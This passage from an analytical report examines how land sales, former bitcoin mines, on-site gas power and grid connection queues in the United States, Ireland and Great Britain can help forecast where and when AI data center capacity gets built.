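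The land also costs less than the revenue lost to a short delay. By the earlier estimate, a data center full of new AI chips loses roughly $290,000 to $400,000 in revenue per megawatt for each month its opening is delayed. A buyer who could open about three months sooner in Ashburn could therefore justify paying for the land there, even if the land at the slower site were free.

A landlord has less reason to pay such a premium because it earns rent on the building while the tenant owns the chips. Anne Dempsey of the broker Colliers says land costs are rising much faster than rents, making many deals uneconomic, according to CRE Daily. Sites may therefore pass from landlords to companies that use the computing themselves, such as Amazon.

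Cheap land saves little relative to the total cost of an AI campus. Vantage's planned Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1,200 acres for 1.4 gigawatts, according to Green Street. At $28,000 an acre, the land would cost about $24,000 per megawatt. That would be a small fraction of the Ashburn cost, but the saving would be less than 2% of the cost of a finished AI campus. Developers have stronger reasons to go to West Texas, including room for a very large site and the chance to generate their own power without waiting for a grid connection.

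### What happened after the sale

The Bristow site in Prince William County has the best-documented history. The homebuilder Stanley Martin assembled its 270 acres in 2021 and 2022. The county rezoned the land for data centers in November 2023, and an appeals court let the rezoning stand after a lawsuit. CoStar News' *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges* (2025) reports that Amazon then bought nearly 188 acres. CRE Daily puts the sale price at 1,272% above the cost of assembling the site, but that cost covers all 270 acres, so the price per acre rose even more, almost twentyfold.

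A forecaster watching land purchases in 2021 would have seen a homebuilder buying land, which doesn't suggest a data center. The rezoning was a much clearer signal, and it came two years before Amazon paid its record price. Four years after the first purchases, the land had been resold, but no data center had been built.

The moving company behind JK Land Holdings assembled the Leesburg site for $57 million, and a few years later, in November 2025, the site sold for almost eleven times as much. Northern Virginia Magazine reports that one property there will become a substation serving the development and other local needs. The planned substation is better evidence of coming construction than the sale price. Elsewhere in northern Virginia, a 44-acre site sold for $39.5 million in 2021, and Amazon later bought it for $120 million.

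JK Land Holdings' 25 acres in Ashburn may take longer. The previous owner, Finmarc, bought them in 2019, and the county has approved a data center. But a tenant has leased the whole property until 2029. If the tenant stays until then, construction will begin ten years after Finmarc's purchase.

Stream Data Centers bought all 55 homes in a subdivision near Chicago in 2024 and knocked them down to make room for three data centers, according to *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land*. At 175 watts per square foot, the planned buildings would use about 370 megawatts. Demolition is stronger evidence than a purchase that a company intends to build, since a speculator would have little reason to destroy homes it could rent out or resell.

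Other sites never become data centers. Knight Frank found owners in Silicon Valley returning planned data center sites to industrial use because they couldn't get enough power. These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because a resale at eleven times the purchase price is more likely to make the news than a developer letting an option expire.

### When high prices send construction elsewhere

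In mid-2025, northern Virginia had 2,078 megawatts of data center capacity under construction and Atlanta had 1,892. A year later, CBRE reported that Atlanta had overtaken northern Virginia, with nearly 2,900 megawatts under construction, even though land in Atlanta cost far less. But northern Virginia added about 1,000 megawatts of finished capacity during that year, roughly twice as much as Atlanta.

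Land prices in northern Virginia are high partly because of the wait for power. CBRE says Dominion's practice of handling new connections in batches has delayed projects and increased competition for approved sites. A site with power becomes more valuable when other sites must wait longer, so its price can rise while construction across the region slows.

Developers are looking farther out for land. One told Virginia Business that it was impossible to find 500 acres of developable land in Loudoun, and is planning a 485-acre campus in King George County instead. Knight Frank reports that buyers spent more than $1.5 billion on data center land around Ashburn and Manassas in 2025, with 47% of that spending outside the core Ashburn area. Amazon's $700 million purchase in Bristow would account for almost exactly that share, so the 47% may mostly reflect one purchase.

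National figures support the idea of a wider shift away from the established markets. Places outside those markets held 77% of construction in mid-2026, according to JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026). CBRE Investment Management says the American construction pipeline shrank by 5.6% in 2025, but its total of 5,994 megawatts fits CBRE's series for the main established markets. The decline may therefore cover only those markets, and construction could still have grown nationally.

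A forecaster can tell these situations apart by checking whether the area is getting more power. If land prices rise along with signed utility contracts and building permits, construction will probably follow in the same area. If prices rise while connection dates slip and existing data centers fill up, much of the growth will probably go to places with more land and faster connections. Silicon Valley is an extreme example, with expensive land and little new capacity.

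### A broker's forecast, one year later

Brokers also publish forecasts of capacity. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2025) gave 2024 capacity for dozens of cities and forecasts for the next two years. The 2026 edition has figures for checking the first year of those forecasts. Knight Frank's figures, unlike CBRE's, include data centers that companies build for themselves.

| Market | Megawatts in 2024 | Growth forecast for 2025 | Growth shown by next edition |
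|---|---|---|---|
| Ashburn | 4,195 | 1,513 | 1,194 |
| Columbus | 1,269 | 511 | 301 |
| Dallas | 1,118 | 394 | 410 |
| Atlanta | 999 | 302 | 410 |
| Chicago | 970 | 115 | 84 |
| Phoenix | 883 | 382 | 910 |

Capacity in Phoenix probably didn't double in a year. Knight Frank seems to have widened what it counts there between editions, so the comparison is safer without Phoenix. For the other five markets combined, the forecast was 18% too high, with the biggest overestimate in Columbus. Some of the missing capacity there may have been only a few months late, because the June 2026 atlas lists 1,958 megawatts in Columbus, more than the 1,780 forecast for the end of 2025.

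The forecast did less well at predicting location. Its error in each market's share of the five-market growth averaged 3.9 percentage points, only slightly better than the 4.1 points from assuming that every market would grow in proportion to its size, which requires no knowledge of land or power. One year and five markets are too few to judge the broker's skill.

There is little sign that Knight Frank inflated its numbers to encourage business. It forecast 27.3 gigawatts for North America in 2025, and the next edition gave 32.2, though a wider count may explain part of the increase. Brokers also disagree about how much capacity has already opened. Knight Frank's atlas lists 653 megawatts of rented space added in the Ashburn market in 2025, while CBRE's totals imply about 1,090.

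### The test nobody has published

No published study appears to have tested whether sales of powered land predict later data center capacity. Mauro's study comes closest, but it explains the price of each site at the time of sale and doesn't track what later opened there.

A proper test would need a record for every parcel, including the date of any option, the date and price of each sale, the usable acres, the zoning, the contracted megawatts and the company behind the buyer. It would also need to link each parcel to its building permits, the date it was energized and its peak power use. The sample should include options that expired and sites that never got power. A site that sold three times should count once, because counting every sale would make speculative trading look like data center construction.

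With those records, a researcher could compare counties using a model such as:

New megawatts three to five years later = a + b × usable acres sold + c × contracted megawatts + d × existing megawatts

The coefficient b measures whether land sales add information beyond the utility contracts and the size of the existing market. If developers mostly buy land after securing power, b could be close to zero, and a forecaster would do better to follow the contracts. Sales from 2019 to 2021 are now old enough for a first attempt to estimate b, although few of those sites were meant for gigawatt AI campuses.

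## Former bitcoin mines and campuses with their own power plants

Some AI campuses stand on land that developers first chose for mining bitcoin. Miners use specialized computers to compete to add transactions to bitcoin's public ledger, and the winners earn new coins. Electricity is a miner's main running cost and a mine doesn't need to be near customers, so mining sites are a nearly pure test of whether cheap power predicts where computing capacity will be built.

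A bitcoin mine offers an AI developer a working grid connection as well as cheap electricity. *Bitcoin Miners Have Signed $114bn of AI Leases and Built a Quarter* (Bizouati-Kennedy, 2026) describes how miners and AI tenants use power differently. Miners switch off when prices spike and restart when they fall. AI tenants usually expect power at least 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of interruption a year. They can't wait for the cheapest hours, so an AI company that rents a former mine is probably paying mainly for the connection.

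### Abilene, from bitcoin plan to AI campus

In December 2021 Lancium, a Houston energy company, won local approval for a campus on about 800 acres at Abilene in West Texas. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), the campus would host bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive work. Lancium's chief executive cited nearby wind and solar power as one reason for choosing the city. The company planned to break ground in early 2022 but didn't until the end of that year, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*.

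Crusoe, a developer that had mined cryptocurrency, then leased part of the land for AI. Crusoe (2024) announced a first phase of 200 megawatts and plans for 1.2 gigawatts.

| Date | Step | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Lancium announces a campus for bitcoin mining | 200, expandable to over 1,000 |
| June 2024 | Crusoe starts building for AI | 200 at first, 1,200 planned |
| March 2025 | Lancium has one substation and is building another | 200 built, 1,000 under construction |
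| By mid-2025 | Crusoe energizes the first two buildings | 200 |
| April 2026 | Four of eight buildings are running | About 600 |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI estimates 824 megawatts of computing equipment | About 990 to 1,150 with cooling |

A forecaster who recorded only Abilene's acreage and megawatts in 2021 would have had the location and nearly the right size about three and a half years before the first AI building opened. But nothing in that announcement distinguished Abilene from mining sites that are still mines, so picking it would have taken luck.

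The substations were a much better clue. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) reported that Lancium had built a 200-megawatt substation and was building a 1-gigawatt one. Their combined capacity matches the 1.2 gigawatts the eight AI buildings need.

Timing was harder to predict. Crusoe (2025) expected to finish the last six buildings in mid-2026, but Crusoe (2026) put completion at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected completion in the third quarter. The campus had most of its planned capacity by November, so the delay was only months.

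Abilene also has its own gas turbines, and accounts of their purpose differ. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Oracle, which operates the data center for OpenAI, has described them as backup for the grid. Thomas, who runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on power projects, says in *Bypassing the Grid* that they let the campus start large training runs before its full grid connection was ready. Thomas puts their capacity at 360 megawatts. At full output, they could have supplied 60% of the campus's power in April 2026. A forecaster who relied on grid use alone could therefore have greatly underestimated Abilene's computing.

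### A new tenant for the expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. On March 7, 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was considering leasing the site, and Nvidia had helped arrange the talks.

Oracle called the reports false and said its wider agreement with OpenAI for 4.5 gigawatts was on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). But OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure confirmed that month that the company had considered expanding Abilene and decided to put the capacity elsewhere. On March 27 Crusoe announced that the new buildings would serve Microsoft. They will have their own 900-megawatt power plant, and Crusoe expects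 to energize the first building in mid-2027.

News reports put the dropped expansion at 600 megawatts, while Crusoe puts Microsoft's at 900. Cooling could account for much of the difference, since Crusoe says Microsoft's two buildings will each support 336 megawatts of computing equipment, or 672 in total.

A forecaster who expected in early March that OpenAI would expand at Abilene, or that Meta would move in, would have been wrong about the tenant but could still have been right about the site. The change of tenant matters more for a forecast of total national capacity. OpenAI's capacity moved to other sites, so the total is higher only if Microsoft wouldn't have built the same amount somewhere else.

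Developers of good sites can also lose time looking for a tenant. Collins (2026) reports in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data* that Crusoe paused a planned data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers, including Google. Crusoe says Google later bought the site, which already had approvals and a plan for power. Satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months at Project Matador, a huge campus that the developer Fermi America planned near Amarillo, Texas. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* attributes this to the lack of a tenant, without which Fermi can't raise the money to build.

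A forecaster can therefore worry less about who the tenant is than about whether the site has a tenant. Microsoft took Abilene's expansion within three weeks of the first reports, but that site had the advantage of being next to a working campus, which few empty sites have.

### Other mines, and those still without AI tenants

Core Scientific, one of the largest bitcoin miners, signed a 12-year contract in June 2024 with CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. VanEck's *Bitcoin Miners' AI Arbitrage Play to Boost Revenue* argued at the time that suitable mines could run AI chips within a year, compared with four years or more for a new site. Core Scientific is developing a 394-megawatt data center in Denton, Texas, near a gas-fired power plant, according to Glenn Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centers. CoreWeave has leased at least 70 megawatts of it.

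Much of a converted site can also remain in use for mining. The miner IREN has a 750-megawatt campus at Childress, Texas, and agreed to supply Microsoft with 200 megawatts of AI computing there, according to Blockport's *AWS, Microsoft Lease Miner Power for AI Data Centers*. Including cooling, that takes about a third of the campus's power capacity. A forecaster who counted all 750 megawatts as AI because of the contract would have overestimated by a factor of almost three.

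Childress attracted a second project in July 2026, when Crusoe (2026) announced a one-gigawatt AI campus there with Lancium, its partner at Abilene. One town is weak evidence, but a bitcoin mine might be a sign that the surrounding area suits AI computing, even if the mine itself never converts.

Owners of other large mining sites were still looking for tenants in June 2026. VanEck's *A Framework for Valuing Bitcoin Miners as AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists 700 megawatts at Rockdale and 400 at Corsicana, both in Texas, where the miner Riot was holding talks. Both sites had basic equipment, and CryptoSlate's *70% of top Bitcoin miners are already using AI income* had earlier cited Corsicana's transformers and switchgear as reasons it could convert quickly. Core Scientific had given one large cloud company the exclusive right to negotiate for its sites at Pecos, Texas, and Muskogee, Oklahoma.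 That right expired without a deal, and three other large cloud companies then began talks.

AI companies probably pass over some mines because they lack a second fiber route, adequate cooling or a power supply steady enough for AI equipment. Some owners also want to keep mining. VanEck describes Riot, CleanSpark and MARA as keeping both mining and AI businesses, with mining still the main one at MARA. An unconverted mine is therefore weak evidence that AI companies rejected the location.

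Sites can also find tenants soon after appearing on such a list. VanEck gave expected dates for the next lease at each of 12 mining companies, and at least four of the companies announced one by early August. TeraWulf missed its predicted quarter by six days. These predictions held up well, although VanEck says it may own shares in the companies it covers, which gives it a reason to be optimistic.

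Delivering the capacity is harder than signing the lease. TeraWulf's lease with Anthropic covers 401 megawatts in Kentucky, the first of which are due in the second half of 2027. CleanSpark expects to start delivering in late 2027, and Core Scientific expects to finish its latest sites by the end of 2028. Of the four new leases, only Bitdeer's, in Norway, has a first phase due in 2026. Three of the four involve substantial new construction, according to Bizouati-Kennedy, so VanEck's earlier promise of conversion within a year is a poor guide to their timing.

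### How much of the miners' power has gone to AI

Sandmark's *Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals* (2026) reports that the research firm Bernstein counted more than 20 AI deals by former miners, covering about 7.5 gigawatts of power. VanEck estimates that miners have delivered about a quarter of the capacity they have leased, which would be a little under 2 gigawatts of Bernstein's total.

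Eight of the largest public bitcoin miners had about 2 gigawatts of capacity operating, more than 5 under construction and another 12 planned, according to figures from the asset manager CoinShares, reported by Advisor Perspectives. The total is at least 19 gigawatts.

7.5 ÷ 19 = 39% contracted for AI

1.9 ÷ 19 = 10% delivered

Both percentages, about two fifths contracted and a tenth delivered, probably overstate how far conversion had gone by mid-2026. Bernstein counted deals by more companies than the eight in the CoinShares total, and some of the contracted megawatts are at new campuses that were never mines.

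Lower bitcoin prices probably explain more of the fall in bitcoin's computing power than conversion to AI does. The network lost about 17% of its computing power between October 2025 and August 2026, or about 180 exahashes per second (a measure of mining speed). Bizouati-Kennedy treats the fall as a sign of conversion to AI, but VanEck (2026) found that the 11 largest public American miners gave up only about 7 exahashes per second in the first quarter of 2026.

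The miners' history partly supports the idea that connections matter more than cheap power. VanEck estimates that converting an existing mine costs $3 million to $4 million per megawatt, compared with $10 million to $12 million for a new site. The saving comes from buildings and electrical equipment already in place. VanEck also found that investors valued miners by how many megawatts they had energized, and paid far more per megawatt for miners with AI leases.

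### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

In June 2024, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (which Epoch AI now lists as SpaceXAI) got power faster by bringing mobile gas generators to Colossus 1, its first data center in Memphis, Tennessee. The first AI chips were running by early September, about four months after work began on the site. Thomas estimates that the project would have opened in 2031 if xAI had waited for an ordinary grid connection in Virginia.

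xAI built Colossus 2 nearby and put gas turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power plant. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

| Date | What satellite images and other evidence showed | Computing equipment in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside an existing building | 0 |
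| September 2025 | Cooling for about 200 megawatts, with turbines not fully connected | 0 |
| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 239 |
| April 2026 | More cooling units and a second group of chips | 490 |
| June 2026 | Enough cooling and power for a further expansion | 946 |
| February 2027, projected | Third building complete | 1,531 |

A forecaster watching for land clearing would have had less than eight months' notice before the first computing began. Watching for a new roof would have given no warning of the first phase, because xAI started in an existing building.

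In mid-2026 the two Colossus sites had 1,498 megawatts of working turbines, according to Thomas. Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling imply that Colossus 2 needed about 1,140 to 1,320 megawatts at full power. The turbines could have met all of that with some left for Colossus 1, but only if nearly all of them ran at once. Operators normally keep some in reserve for repairs, so the grid probably supplied part of the power, though most of it could still have come from the turbines.

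The public could have learned that xAI wanted grid power, since Epoch AI's sources include an update from MLGW, the public utility in Memphis, that mentions power requests for Colossus 2. A queue-based forecast might therefore have identified Memphis. It would probably have missed the project's size and timing, because a request to the utility doesn't cover power from turbines in another state, and a forecaster would have expected the usual wait for new lines.

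Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center in September 2026. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The error in these estimates can easily exceed the gap between the two, but whatever their order, the queue-based forecast would have understated one of the two or three largest sites in the world.

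Tracking construction worked better, though not perfectly. Epoch AI had forecast that Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026. Its estimate after the June expansion was 1.1 million, and it expects the next large addition in February 2027. If both the estimate and the date are right, the forecast was about a quarter too high.

The tenant changed at Colossus 2 too. Anthropic began using it in June 2026, and the software company Cursor also uses it. A forecaster who assigned all of its power capacity to xAI's own models would have predicted the site correctly but not whose AI it would run.

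### How much planned capacity will make its own power

Thomas found that in mid-2026, 59 American data center projects planned to generate power on site. Together they would have about 90 gigawatts, more than a quarter of the country's planned data center capacity.

| Status of the power plant | Projects | Gigawatts | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 | 36% |
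| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2% |

In February, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 projects totaling 56 gigawatts, about 30% of planned capacity. That 56 gigawatts has since grown by more than half while the share has fallen, which implies that Cleanview's national total grew from about 190 gigawatts to as much as 360. The share depends heavily on how many doubtful grid-powered projects that total includes.

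Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports BloombergNEF's count of 114 gigawatts of planned on-site gas power worldwide, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. BloombergNEF found about 7.5 gigawatts under construction, far more than the 1.1 gigawatts in the table, but the two figures may measure different things. Thomas gives a similar figure, 7.8 gigawatts, for the planned power of campuses where any construction has begun, even if work on the power plant hasn't.

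Most of this capacity won't open soon. Cleanview expects about 3 gigawatts of on-site power to be operating at the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 at the end of 2027. Even the higher number is about 14% of what developers have planned.

On-site power can still supply a large share of new capacity. S&P Global reports a projection that it will meet about a quarter of new data center demand by 2030. In April 2026, Epoch AI listed seven American sites for OpenAI's Stargate project. Three of them, with 5.4 of the roughly 9.6 gigawatts planned, had on-site power as their only listed source. A forecaster who relied on grid connection queues could miss more than half of the project's planned capacity.

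Developers pay a lot for this speed. On-site power costs about $160 to $170 per megawatt-hour, S&P Global says, at least twice what large customers typically pay a utility. For a gigawatt campus running all year, the extra cost is at least $700 million. But Microsoft agreed to pay the computing company Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 megawatts in New Jersey, or about $970 million a month per gigawatt. At that price, opening three weeks sooner brings in enough revenue to cover a year of the extra cost. At the lower revenue estimate given earlier, the campus would have to open about two months sooner.

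Many developers plan to connect their campuses to the grid later, which creates another problem for forecasters. In Sterling, Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data center entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 because the utility couldn't connect it for years. A forecast based on grid connections would miss this site now. When Vantage connects it, the utility will record a large new customer even though the computing is already there. Anyone who adds a list of on-site power projects to a grid queue may also count the same campus twice.

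### Air permits, gas supply and turbine orders

Thomas used hundreds of permits and other filings to find campuses with their own power plants. The air permits often listed the turbine models, which press releases tend to leave out. A permit also gives an exact location, unlike a queue total.

But a developer with a permit may not build. Of the 35.6 gigawatts in the table that had at least reached the permit stage, only 9% was operating or under construction. Developers announced most of these projects after the start of 2025, so that share should rise, but a forecast for 2027 that counted every permitted megawatt would almost certainly be too high.

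Some permits may also come too late to help forecasters. GE Vernova says it can install one of its trailer-mounted turbines in 14 days, so a developer with a permit and a gas supply can add power between two satellite photographs. Ohio has the most on-site power under construction of any state, and a 2025 law there removes a source of warning by letting the state approve on-site power plants in 45 days without public notice or a hearing.

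Gas supply helps narrow down the region. Five states have 83% of the proposed on-site capacity, which Thomas links to nearby gas production and permissive rules. Texas has the Permian Basin, while Ohio and Pennsylvania have large shale gas fields. But a site in a gas-rich region may still not get a pipeline. New Mexico blocked one that would have supplied a 2.45-gigawatt plant for a Stargate campus, and Thomas now expects that campus to miss its 2027 opening date.

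Turbine orders are better evidence of how much power a company expects to need than of where it will use that power. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from GE Vernova and another 29 from Boom Supersonic, which is good evidence that it expects to need a lot of power. But Thomas lists 840 megawatts of Crusoe's turbines as going to "Stargate Abilene or other sites," so even a confirmed order may not show where the turbines will go.

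A campus that makes its own power can't open until its last requirement is met. At the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, five buildings were going up while satellite images still showed no power equipment. In New Jersey, Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for the 400-megawatt gas plant that most of its deliveries to Microsoft depend on. A forecast based only on the buildings would have put both openings too early.

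## Ireland and Great Britain: when the grid closes or the queue overflows

An American developer who can't get power in one state can try another or install gas turbines. Ireland and Great Britain each have one transmission grid operator and one energy regulator, so a single decision can affect almost every project there. Electricity is also expensive in both, which makes them a useful test of whether developers go where power is cheap.

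### Irish growth despite high prices

Very large business customers in Ireland paid 15.02 pence per kilowatt-hour, including taxes, in the second half of 2025, according to a British government comparison of 14 countries cited in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). The median price was 10.47 pence and the French price was 6.23, so a forecaster who ranked countries from cheapest to most expensive would have put Ireland well down the list.

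Data centers nevertheless used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, according to the CSO, the national statistics office.

| Year | Data centers' use (gigawatt-hours) | Increase on previous year | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,240 | | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 242 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 280 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 420 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 308 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 540 | 11% |
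| 2021 | 4,012 | 982 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 1,261 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 1,066 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 634 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 690 | 23% |

This is weaker evidence against price as a predictor than it looks. The comparison covers one half-year, long after developers chose most of these sites, and the data centers may have pushed the price up themselves. Ireland was also much cheaper than the United Kingdom, where comparable customers paid 21.76 pence, the highest price among the 14 countries. British data centers drew only about 4,500 gigawatt-hours from the grid in 2024, less than Irish data centers did, even though the British economy is far larger.

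Most of the Irish capacity is around Dublin. Data centers use about half of the metered electricity in Dublin and neighboring Meath, according to O'Neill and Loughrey's *Re-balancing the Digital Bargain*. The usual explanations for this concentration are tax, company headquarters, fiber and climate. Ireland taxed trading profits at 12.5% for two decades, and Google, Meta and other American technology companies ran their European businesses from Dublin. Undersea cables link the city to Britain and beyond, and mild weather lets operators cool their buildings with outside air for much of the year.

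These explanations are hard to separate because they all apply to the same city. Tax alone can't explain the choice, since a company can book profits in Ireland without putting its servers there. An early start probably helped too, because Amazon opened its first European cloud region in Ireland in 2007 and cloud companies like to expand near data centers they already run.

### A halt that took years to reach the meters

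In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), Ireland's energy regulator, told grid companies to offer a data center a connection only if the electricity system could accommodate it. The companies had to consider whether the grid in that area was congested, whether the site could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its demand in a shortage. The CRU opposed a formal moratorium, but the law firm William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* describes the result as a moratorium in practice. EirGrid, which operates the transmission grid, indicated soon afterward that it didn't expect to offer new connections around Dublin until about 2028.

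Irish data centers used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, so a forecast that they would stop growing would have been badly wrong. Their annual use rose by 3,651 gigawatt-hours over those four years, compared with 2,250 in the four years before the halt. Their average draw rose from about 480 megawatts in the last quarter of 2021 to about 900 in the last quarter of 2025.

Most of that growth must have come from sites that already had connection agreements, because few others could connect. The CSO's figures don't separate these sites from the others, or new buildings from existing ones that were adding equipment. But sites with agreements could keep growing in both ways after the grid closed to new applicants.

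The annual increase shrank from 1,261 gigawatt-hours in 2022 to 690 in 2025. The halt is unlikely to explain the smaller increase in 2023, because a data center refused a connection in 2022 probably would not have opened by then anyway. It may explain some of the slower growth in 2024 and 2025, when fewer sites with older contracts remained.

Data centers can still use more electricity under their existing contracts, and EirGrid expects their use to rise from 9.4 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 14.6 in 2034, according to the CRU. The 2025 figure is 23% higher than the CSO's metered total for that year, perhaps because the two organizations count different sites. If use instead grows from the CSO's total at EirGrid's rate, it would reach about 11.9 terawatt-hours in 2034.

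### Connections that come with power plants

The CRU replaced its 2021 direction in December 2025. The new policy applies to all new data center applications, as Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) explains, but leaves existing contracts alone. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the criteria for connections above 10 megavolt-amperes, or up to about 10 megawatts. A data center of that size needs to provide:

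- generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the power it has requested and sells into the wholesale market;
- new Irish renewable projects that produce at least 80% as much electricity as it uses each year, with up to six years to get them running.

Suppose a 100-megawatt data center runs at 70% of capacity on average. It would use about 613 gigawatt-hours a year, and about 490 of those would have to come from new renewables. If Irish wind farms produce 30% of their maximum output over a year, the developer would have to support about 190 megawatts of new wind turbines, on top of 100 megawatts of generation or batteries near the site.

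These rules give forecasters more signs to look for. A planning application for a gas plant or a large battery beside an industrial site could reveal a data center before construction starts. The wind farms are less useful as a warning because they can open years after the data center. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) associates such requirements with both faster connections and more gas plants on the grid.

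The policy may also move projects away from Dublin. Grid companies used to judge whole regions, but now they have to assess each project's specific location and regularly publish where the network has spare capacity. That information narrows the list of possible sites but doesn't show which ones developers want. Projects that apply under the new rules will probably add little to metered demand until late in the decade.

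### How Britain's queue tripled

Great Britain kept its grid open to applicants, and the queue for connections became very long. Ofgem's *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator, reports that the demand queue grew from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts in June 2025, compared with peak demand of 45 gigawatts for the whole country. Nearly all the growth was on the high-voltage transmission network, where requests rose from 17 gigawatts to 97.

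Data centers accounted for about 73 gigawatts of the queue across some 315 projects. The 206 projects of at least 100 megawatts made up 93% of that capacity. The average request was about 230 megawatts, while the average British data center in 2025 was 12 megawatts, according to evidence that NESO, the National Energy System Operator, gave to a parliamentary committee.

Ofgem calls these 125 gigawatts "contracted," but the developers have committed to much less than they would in Ohio, where a data center's contract requires 12 years of minimum payments. A British developer could accept a connection offer cheaply and keep what Ofgem describes as an option to build, with no obligation. A connection adds so much to the value of land that a developer with several sites might need to sell only one to make a good return on them all.

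Some of the growth came from developers changing their plans. At least 9 gigawatts of projects in the transmission queue switched from batteries to data centers between May 2024 and August 2025. A forecaster would see this as new data center demand, although the same developers already held those places in the queue.

Reforms to the queue may have encouraged such switching. In December 2025 NESO finished reordering the queue to favor projects that were ready to proceed. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, generation and storage projects also had to show that the country needed them, but demand projects did not. A battery developer who feared failing the test of need could avoid it by switching to a data center project. NESO (2025) announced that 99 gigawatts of transmission-connected demand had kept a place in the queue.

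A project could be ready without having a customer. NESO's *Demand Call for Input (CFI) High Level Summary* (2026), a voluntary survey of the queue, found that only 32% of data center projects had secured a customer for their computing. Developers of many of the others said a customer was waiting for a firm connection date. Requiring a customer before giving a date could therefore eliminate some good projects.

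The survey's results on financing are inconsistent. The text says a significant majority of all projects are financially committed, but the chart shows only 94 of 243. For data centers, the chart shows 71 committed and 77 not, so about half are committed even if the chart's labels are swapped.

### 75.8 gigawatts waiting and 2 running

Ofgem's latest count is 373 data center projects totaling 75.8 gigawatts, according to *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds* (Campbell, 2026). Campbell works for Foxglove, which campaigns against the expansion, but quotes the regulator's figures directly. Compared with the July consultation, the number of projects is up 18% but the capacity only 4%, so the additions seem to be smaller projects, or ones that Ofgem had not previously identified as data centers.

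About 2 gigawatts of data centers are connected, so the queue is 38 times as large. The 2-gigawatt figure is fairly reliable. A recent government document gives about 2 gigawatts in more than 220 data centers, and an earlier one, summarized in CMS's *Powering the Future*, gives 1.6 gigawatts in about 450 for 2024. The government evidently changed which buildings it counts, but small server rooms add so little capacity that the totals are still close.

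NESO's 2025 forecast was that 5.2 gigawatts would be connected by 2030, within a range of 3.7 to 6.3. That would mean adding about 3.2 gigawatts, which is 4% of the present queue and less than half of the 8.2 gigawatts that Ofgem says have connection dates by 2030. NESO therefore seems to expect many projects with dates to open late or never. Anthony at GridteamAI cites a newer NESO forecast that reaches only 8.7 gigawatts in 2036.

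NESO has also lowered its forecast of how much electricity these data centers will use. In 2025 it expected them to use just over 20 terawatt-hours in 2030, but by September 2026 it expected 14.6 terawatt-hours in 2031. Companies in the industry had told NESO that data centers take seven years on average to reach full demand, and that the largest may never use the full capacity of their connection.

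### A price for staying in the queue

Ofgem's proposed remedy resembles Ohio's. Data centers above 40 megawatts would have to guarantee between £237,500 and £712,500 for each megawatt they requested. They would get the money back when the site was energized and lose it if they dropped out. For a 500-megawatt project, the guarantee would be £119 million to £356 million. Even the lower rate is several times the $50,000 per megawatt that Texas requires from some projects in Batch Zero.

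Developers would also have to show at set stages that they had a credible customer, had ordered equipment with long delivery times and could pay for construction. Both requirements would apply to projects already in the queue. Ofgem planned to decide later in 2026.

Of 120 responses to Ofgem's earlier call for views, 76 supported some kind of fee, but only 18 favored the version Ofgem chose, which requires the full guarantee at the start. More respondents preferred guarantees that shrink or grow as a project advances. Ofgem thinks the upfront version will best deter weak projects. The consultancy Frontier Economics accepts that speculation is a problem but warns in *Datacentre Connections* (2026) that the fee could create another.

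If Ofgem adopts the fee, the queue will probably shrink sharply, as AEP Ohio's did. The locations of the remaining projects would be much better evidence of where developers intend to build than today's queue is.

### Have AI Growth Zones moved projects?

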